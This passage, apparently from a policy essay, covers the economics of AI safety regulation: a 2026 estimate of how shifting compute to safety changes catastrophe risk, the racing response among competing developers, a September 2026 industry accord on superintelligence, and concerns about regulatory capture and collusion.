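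The regulator could instead require more safety work without slowing capability research. Gan (2026) estimates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the dangerous period. But that estimate is for a single regulated developer. Competing developers respond to better safety by racing faster. If three competing developers all raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

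Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

Critics of the calls for restraint warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading developers and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because a limit on research could stop new companies from catching up, and companies that meet to agree on a slower pace could also agree on higher prices. A limit on returns could then keep the protected companies from overcharging their customers. It would not have to slow development, since the limit on research would do that.
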